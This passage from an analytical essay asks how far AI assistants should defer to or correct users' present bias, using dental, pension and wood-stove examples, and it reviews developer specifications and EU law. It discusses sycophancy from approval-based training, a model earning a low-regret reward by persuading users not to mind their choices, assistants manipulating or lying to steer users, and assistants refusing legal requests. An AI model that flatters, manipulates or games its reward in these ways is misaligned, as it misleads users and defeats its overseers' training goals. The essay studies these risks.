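The third argument is that training already biases models toward the present. Developers who train a model on ratings given straight after an answer reward it for siding with how the user feels at the time, as research on sycophancy suggests. A model that seems to be just following the user's wishes may therefore already give later harm too little weight.

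That is a reason to remove the tilt, but adding an opposite bias to offset it is risky because nobody knows how large the tilt is. Suppose training has cut the weight a model gives to later harm from 1 to 0.8. Its designers guess that the weight is 0.6 and divide by 0.6 to compensate. The weight becomes 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so the assistant counts a later toothache of 9 units as 12 and urges patients to accept 10 units of discomfort now to avoid it.

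### An assistant that users can ask to disagree

In *Position*, the fullest proposal for correction, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should train and test at least one mode for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply, and let users choose whether to switch it on. They would leave the ordinary mode unchanged for coding, summaries and other work that people can judge at once.

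In the new mode, users would pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles at any time.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated for weeks, it helps the person avoid facing the truth, but no rating of a single reply will ever penalise it. They describe three ways to train a model to do better, in rising order of cost:

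- Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or see another person's view.
- Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and reward replies that improve the forecast.
- Follow users up over time, and train the assistant to prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret.

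In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. The study shows a problem with existing advice, but it doesn't show that the new mode would solve it. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained in any of these ways improves people's lives.

The paper answers four objections. The first is that users will find such an assistant preachy, and the paper replies that nobody has to switch it on. The second is that following people for weeks would be intrusive and unreliable. The paper replies that companies already optimise for engagement, which shapes people's lives without anyone checking how. The third is that a redesigned interface would be enough. The paper disagrees, because a model trained for approval would keep working against the new design. The fourth is paternalism. Here the paper relies on choice, explanation and the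 user's power to overrule the assistant, but concedes that defaults and labels can still steer people.

Requiring patients to opt in avoids most of the paternalism, but it raises a problem familiar from commitment devices. A naive patient expects to turn up next month and so sees no need for a coach. A sophisticated one might switch the coach on when booking, then switch it off on the morning of the appointment before asking to cancel. A 20-minute delay before the coach turned off would help present-biased users more, provided they had agreed to the delay when they switched it on.

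### The case for doing as asked

Users usually know more about their own lives than an advisory system does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for its models, says that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what they will do with an answer. A patient who cancels a treatment may have remembered that it hurts more than they expected. A worker who wants to cash out a pension may owe rent. An assistant that treats every such request as present bias will often be wrong.

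Users don't know everything that bears on their choices. A dental patient knows best how much the drill frightens them, but the assistant may know more about what happens to an untreated tooth. The assistant can also ask the patient about anything it doesn't know.

Autonomy is a separate reason to obey, and would be one even if the assistant were always right about the consequences. People have a claim to run their own lives, and an adviser that cancels only the appointments it thinks worth cancelling takes some of that control from the patient. However, an assistant doesn't take a decision away from someone by telling them something unwelcome. Mentioning the toothache would respect the patient more than keeping quiet to keep the conversation pleasant. Autonomy counts most strongly against refusing the request or repeating the same argument until the patient gives in.

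Scale also matters. If 1,000 dentists each advise 1,000 patients, and each dentist has a 10 percent chance of holding a mistaken belief that makes the advice harmful, about 100,000 patients get bad advice, and somebody may notice that the other dentists' patients do better. If one chatbot with the same 10 percent chance of error advises all million patients, the expected number who get bad advice is still 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. If it is a million, there is no well-advised group to compare them with.

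An assistant that serves what users ask for has the same weakness as one that corrects for present bias, because its tendency to agree with people also reaches every user at once. But a company can correct one system more easily than a hundred human advisers, and it can give a random share of users different advice and compare the results. Because its advice reaches so many people, the company has a strong reason to test it, whichever policy it adopts.

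The last worry is that the system's advice may reflect its own slant. When Fulay and colleagues asked models to vote as trustees, the votes moved towards the models' own opinions, and only part of that shift came from looking further ahead. An assistant that claims to speak for the patient's future self may be expressing its developer's preference for caution. Tying advice to a goal the patient has stated limits this, because the patient can check whether the advice serves that goal. It can't remove the slant, since the assistant still decides which of the patient's goals to mention.

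### When the advice changes the judge

Asking patients later whether they were glad of the advice might not settle the matter. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, describes a case in which asking later wouldn't help.

*Humans are not agents* gives the example of someone who doesn't want to live past 100, but who will want, in every year of life, to survive until the next. The person has no settled view about which of these conflicting preferences should win. An AI system that manages their diary must arrange a meeting with one of two philosophers. One would persuade them to follow their long-term preference and the other their short-term one, and whichever they meet first will convince them for good. The system is supposed to serve the person's preferences, but by choosing the philosopher it chooses what those preferences will be.

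An assistant could do something similar to a dental patient who is unsure whether to trust the booking or the feeling on the day.

| What the assistant argues | Whom the patient comes to side with | What the patient says later |
|---|---|---|
| Plans deserve more trust than moods | The self who booked | "I'm glad you made me go" |
| Feelings on the day are the real evidence | The self who cancelled | "I'm glad you let me off" |

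If the two arguments are equally persuasive, every patient approves of whichever advice they got. Their approval is sincere, but it can't justify choosing one argument over the other, because either would have produced it.

This is also a problem for the most ambitious training method that Anderson and colleagues suggest. If developers reward conversations that lead to less regret, a model can earn the reward either by helping people choose well or by persuading them not to mind what they chose.

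Armstrong's case is deliberately extreme. Real people change their minds again, and a real assistant could introduce both philosophers, or neither. The problem also affects only some kinds of evidence. The assistant's philosophy does not change whether the tooth decays, but someone still has to weigh the toothache against the treatment, and the advice can alter that judgement.

Researchers could measure how much of the approval is of this kind by randomly assigning patients to hear one of the two arguments. If 90 percent of each group approved, the approval rates would give no reason to prefer either argument. If 90 percent approved of going and 60 percent of staying at home, the difference would be weak evidence for going, though it might only mean that the first argument was more persuasive. Better still, researchers could let each group hear the other side before asking whether they approve,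 or ask people in advance which kind of argument they would want an adviser to use.

### Limits on how far an adviser may change someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and try to set limits on how. They treat a person's preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. In their model, these preferences change over time along with the person's beliefs and circumstances, partly in response to what the system does and how its interface presents things. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, but it may only use policies that meet five conditions:

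- Inner coherence: the system keeps conflict between the layers below a set level.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person does not regret how things went by more than a set amount.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity: the system does not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
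- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it protects their future options.

Reflective endorsement does not solve Armstrong's problem, because people judge with the preferences they end up with. Patients persuaded by either philosopher would endorse their new preferences. Requiring coherence doesn't favor either philosopher, since a patient can resolve the conflict by going to the dentist or by ceasing to care about the tooth.

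The bounded influence condition addresses the problem most directly. It limits the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, both on any one date and summed over all dates. Suppose a patient's preferences consist only of β, which would stay at 0.75 without help, and a coach raises it by 0.01 a week for ten weeks, to 0.85. The weekly gaps run from 0.01 to 0.10 and add up to 0.55, so they exceed a total limit of 0.5 in the tenth week.

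Because the formula adds up the gap on every date, a lasting change keeps using up the budget after the coaching stops. Even a small permanent improvement in someone's patience would eventually exceed any fixed limit. Kanwal and Tran also intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits only how far they have moved. With a cap of 0.05, a coach could raise β to 0.80 overnight or over five weeks.

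A more serious problem is that what the rule allows depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no advice, the two philosophers may move an undecided person equally far, so the rule allows both or forbids both. If the baseline is a sensible friend who would urge the patient to go, only the second philosopher exceeds the limit. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education, and admit that no intervention is the wrong baseline for someone already on a path to addiction. They leave the baseline and all the limits for others to set.

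They do improve on an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. That test rules out almost everything except doing nothing.

The last two conditions are more useful in practice. Under epistemic integrity, an assistant must not exaggerate the toothache, even to get the patient to see a dentist. When nobody is sure what the person will want, empowerment is a reason to reschedule an appointment rather than cancel it, and to withdraw part of a pension rather than all of it.

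### Between obeying and overruling

An assistant has many options besides cancelling the appointment and refusing to cancel it. Each makes a different assumption about what has gone wrong.

| Option | What the assistant does for the dental patient | What it assumes about the patient's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Cancels at once | There isn't one, or it is the patient's own business |
| Do the arithmetic | Works out the likely cost and pain of waiting | The patient has miscalculated |
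| Show the delayed or unseen harm | Describes months of dull ache | The patient has overlooked something |
| Ask about goals | Asks whether they still want the tooth fixed | The patient has lost sight of a goal they still hold |
| Keep an earlier rule | Waits 20 minutes before cancelling, as the patient asked when booking | The patient foresaw this lapse and judged it correctly |
| Recommend with reasons | Advises going, and explains why | The patient has weighed things badly but can recognise a better argument |
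| Set a changeable default | Books the next free slot unless the patient objects | The patient would otherwise let things slide, and would notice an unwanted booking |
| Refuse | Won't cancel | The patient can't judge this, and the assistant can |

Showing people the arithmetic helps those who misjudge compound growth, but it doesn't correct present bias. The patient in the original example already knew the figures and would still be comparing 10 with 9 after hearing them again. Describing the toothache vividly might change their mind, but if they had overlooked nothing, the assistant would be pressuring them rather than informing them.

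Present bias depends on when people decide, so the most suitable options change the timing of the decision. According to the β, δ model, a patient asked the evening before an appointment will still give the answer that reflects their long-run preferences. An assistant could therefore ask at the time of booking what it should do if the patient later wants to cancel, then follow that rule on the morning of the appointment. The rule should allow for surprises, such as a job loss or a fever, because these differ from the lapse the patient foresaw.

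#### Cashing out a pension

A 35-year-old who is changing jobs asks an assistant how to withdraw a pension of $10,000. If tax and penalties took 30 percent, the user would receive $7,000. At 4 percent a year above inflation, the untouched pension would grow to about $32,400 in 30 years, or $27,600 after 15 percent tax. Many people underestimate such growth, so the arithmetic is worth showing even if the user didn't ask for it.

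The assistant should then ask what the money is for. If it is for a holiday, the assistant has good reason to recommend leaving the pension alone. But suppose the worker owes $7,000 on a credit card at 2 percent a month. Paying that off over five years takes $201 a month, and about $5,100 of the total is interest. If the worker keeps the pension and makes these payments, the pension will be worth about $12,200 after five years. If they use the pension to clear the debt and save the $201 a month at 4 percent a year instead, they will have about $13,300.

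Withdrawing the money is slightly better, as long as the worker saves the $201. A present-biased person may sincerely expect to save it but then spend it. The assistant can suggest an automatic transfer that starts the same day and that the worker can cancel, which addresses the likely mistake without blocking a sensible decision. Refusing would be hard to defend, because the assistant can't tell whether the worker needs the money for rent, an illness or a debt. A short delay would be reasonable if the worker had agreed to it, since they could still withdraw the money tomorrow but would find it hard to put back.

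#### Cancelling the dentist

The assistant can't tell from the booking and cancellation alone whether the patient is present-biased and would gain 2 units by going, or has remembered that the treatment causes 13 units of discomfort and would lose 1. Let p be the probability that the patient is present-biased, and c the harm of pressing them to go, in annoyance and lost control. If pressing always worked, it would be worthwhile when 2p − (1 − p) > c, or p > (1 + c)/3.

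If c were zero, pressing would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded one third. At p = 0.5, which is about all that the patient's behaviour can establish, pressing is worthwhile only if c is below half a unit. A single question has a much lower c than an argument, and the answer improves the estimate of p. "I know I should go, but I can't face it" makes a lapse more likely, while "it hurt more than I expected last time" makes it less likely.

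After the first answer, the assistant could recommend going, or offer practical help such as asking the dentist about sedation, which would reduce the discomfort rather than dispute how much it matters. After the second, it should probably cancel the appointment and mention what to watch for in the tooth. In either case, the assistant should carry out a repeated request unless the patient had set a stricter rule in advance.

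#### A purchase that harms the neighbours

Suppose someone asks an assistant to find the cheapest wood-burning stove for a terraced house. The stove will save the buyer 10 units over ten years, and its smoke will eventually do half a unit of harm to each of 40 neighbours, or 20 units in all.

A buyer with no present bias, who cares equally about every year of their own life, still gains 10 units from the stove. Correcting for present bias would, if anything, make the stove more attractive, because the savings come later. The buyer may never regret the purchase, so neither their long-run judgement nor their later approval counts against it. Any objection comes from the neighbours, who haven't agreed to the purchase and aren't part of the conversation.

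Paternalism means influencing a person's choice for that person's own good, so an assistant that mentions the smoke for the neighbours' sake is not being paternalistic. The buyer's right to make mistakes with their own life doesn't include a right to harm other people's health. Nor does the buyer's discounting apply to the neighbours, for whom an illness in ten years would be just as bad as one now. A warning about smoke in the buyer's own living room would be for the buyer's own good, so the earlier arguments about autonomy would apply to it.

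The assistant's natural first step is to tell the buyer about the harm from the smoke, because it is spread thinly over many people and years and the buyer may never have thought of it. The assistant could also list cleaner heaters first, as long as it explains why and still shows the cheapest stove. Anderson and colleagues include limits on harm to other people in their proposed wellbeing mode, arguing that a system trained to satisfy its current user takes little account of such harm.

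An assistant can still misjudge other people's interests or preach about them. Refusing to help with a legal purchase would substitute the assistant's moral judgement for the law, so it should refuse only if the harm is more serious than in this case, or under a public rule that users can read and dispute.

### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, mostly favours serving users' stated preferences. It aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and makes as many rules as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". It also prohibits using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

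The rules for conflicting instructions matter more for present bias. When two messages from the same user conflict, the later one takes precedence. Suppose a patient writes "don't let me cancel" when booking and "cancel it" in the same conversation a month later. On a plain reading, the assistant should cancel. The rule probably wasn't written with present bias in mind, and it makes sense for someone who has changed their mind, but it always favours what the user said last. However, developers' instructions outrank users', so a company could build an appointments app that enforced whatever delay its users had chosen. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report an update to the rules on 18 August 2026 but mention no change to the order of instructions.

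OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This requires more than following instructions, because someone has to decide which time on the site is beneficial. The company is permissive about harm to other people. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write it, and raising ethical questions first counts as a violation. OpenAI argues that it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale if its models chose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society. That is a fair objection to refusing the request, but a less persuasive objection to including one sentence about the harm from smoke.

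*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses long-term interests more explicitly. Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview" and also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. In the dentist example, Claude would likewise recommend keeping the appointment, explain why, and then cancel it as asked.

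The document is harder to apply where it relies on users' later judgement. Under it, dependence on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard is open to Armstrong's objection when conversations with Claude have shaped the reflection. Anthropic also wants people to leave a conversation feeling better off. The sycophancy experiments suggest that flattery can produce that feeling, although Anthropic condemns flattery and doesn't want Claude to be engaging in the way that compulsive apps are.

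Both companies say their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents show the developers' aims and not what users get.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, limits how AI systems may steer people. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related clause bans systems that are likely to cause significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but it does not list present bias.

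An assistant that tricked workers into cashing out their pensions to buy something could well fall under the Article 5 ban on manipulation. One that lied about a toothache to get a patient to a useful treatment probably would not, because the patient comes to no significant harm. The law therefore leaves much well-meant manipulation to developers' own rules. Article 5 also doesn't require an assistant to mention a later harm that the user has overlooked, so a chatbot that cancelled every dental appointment on request would probably be within the law.
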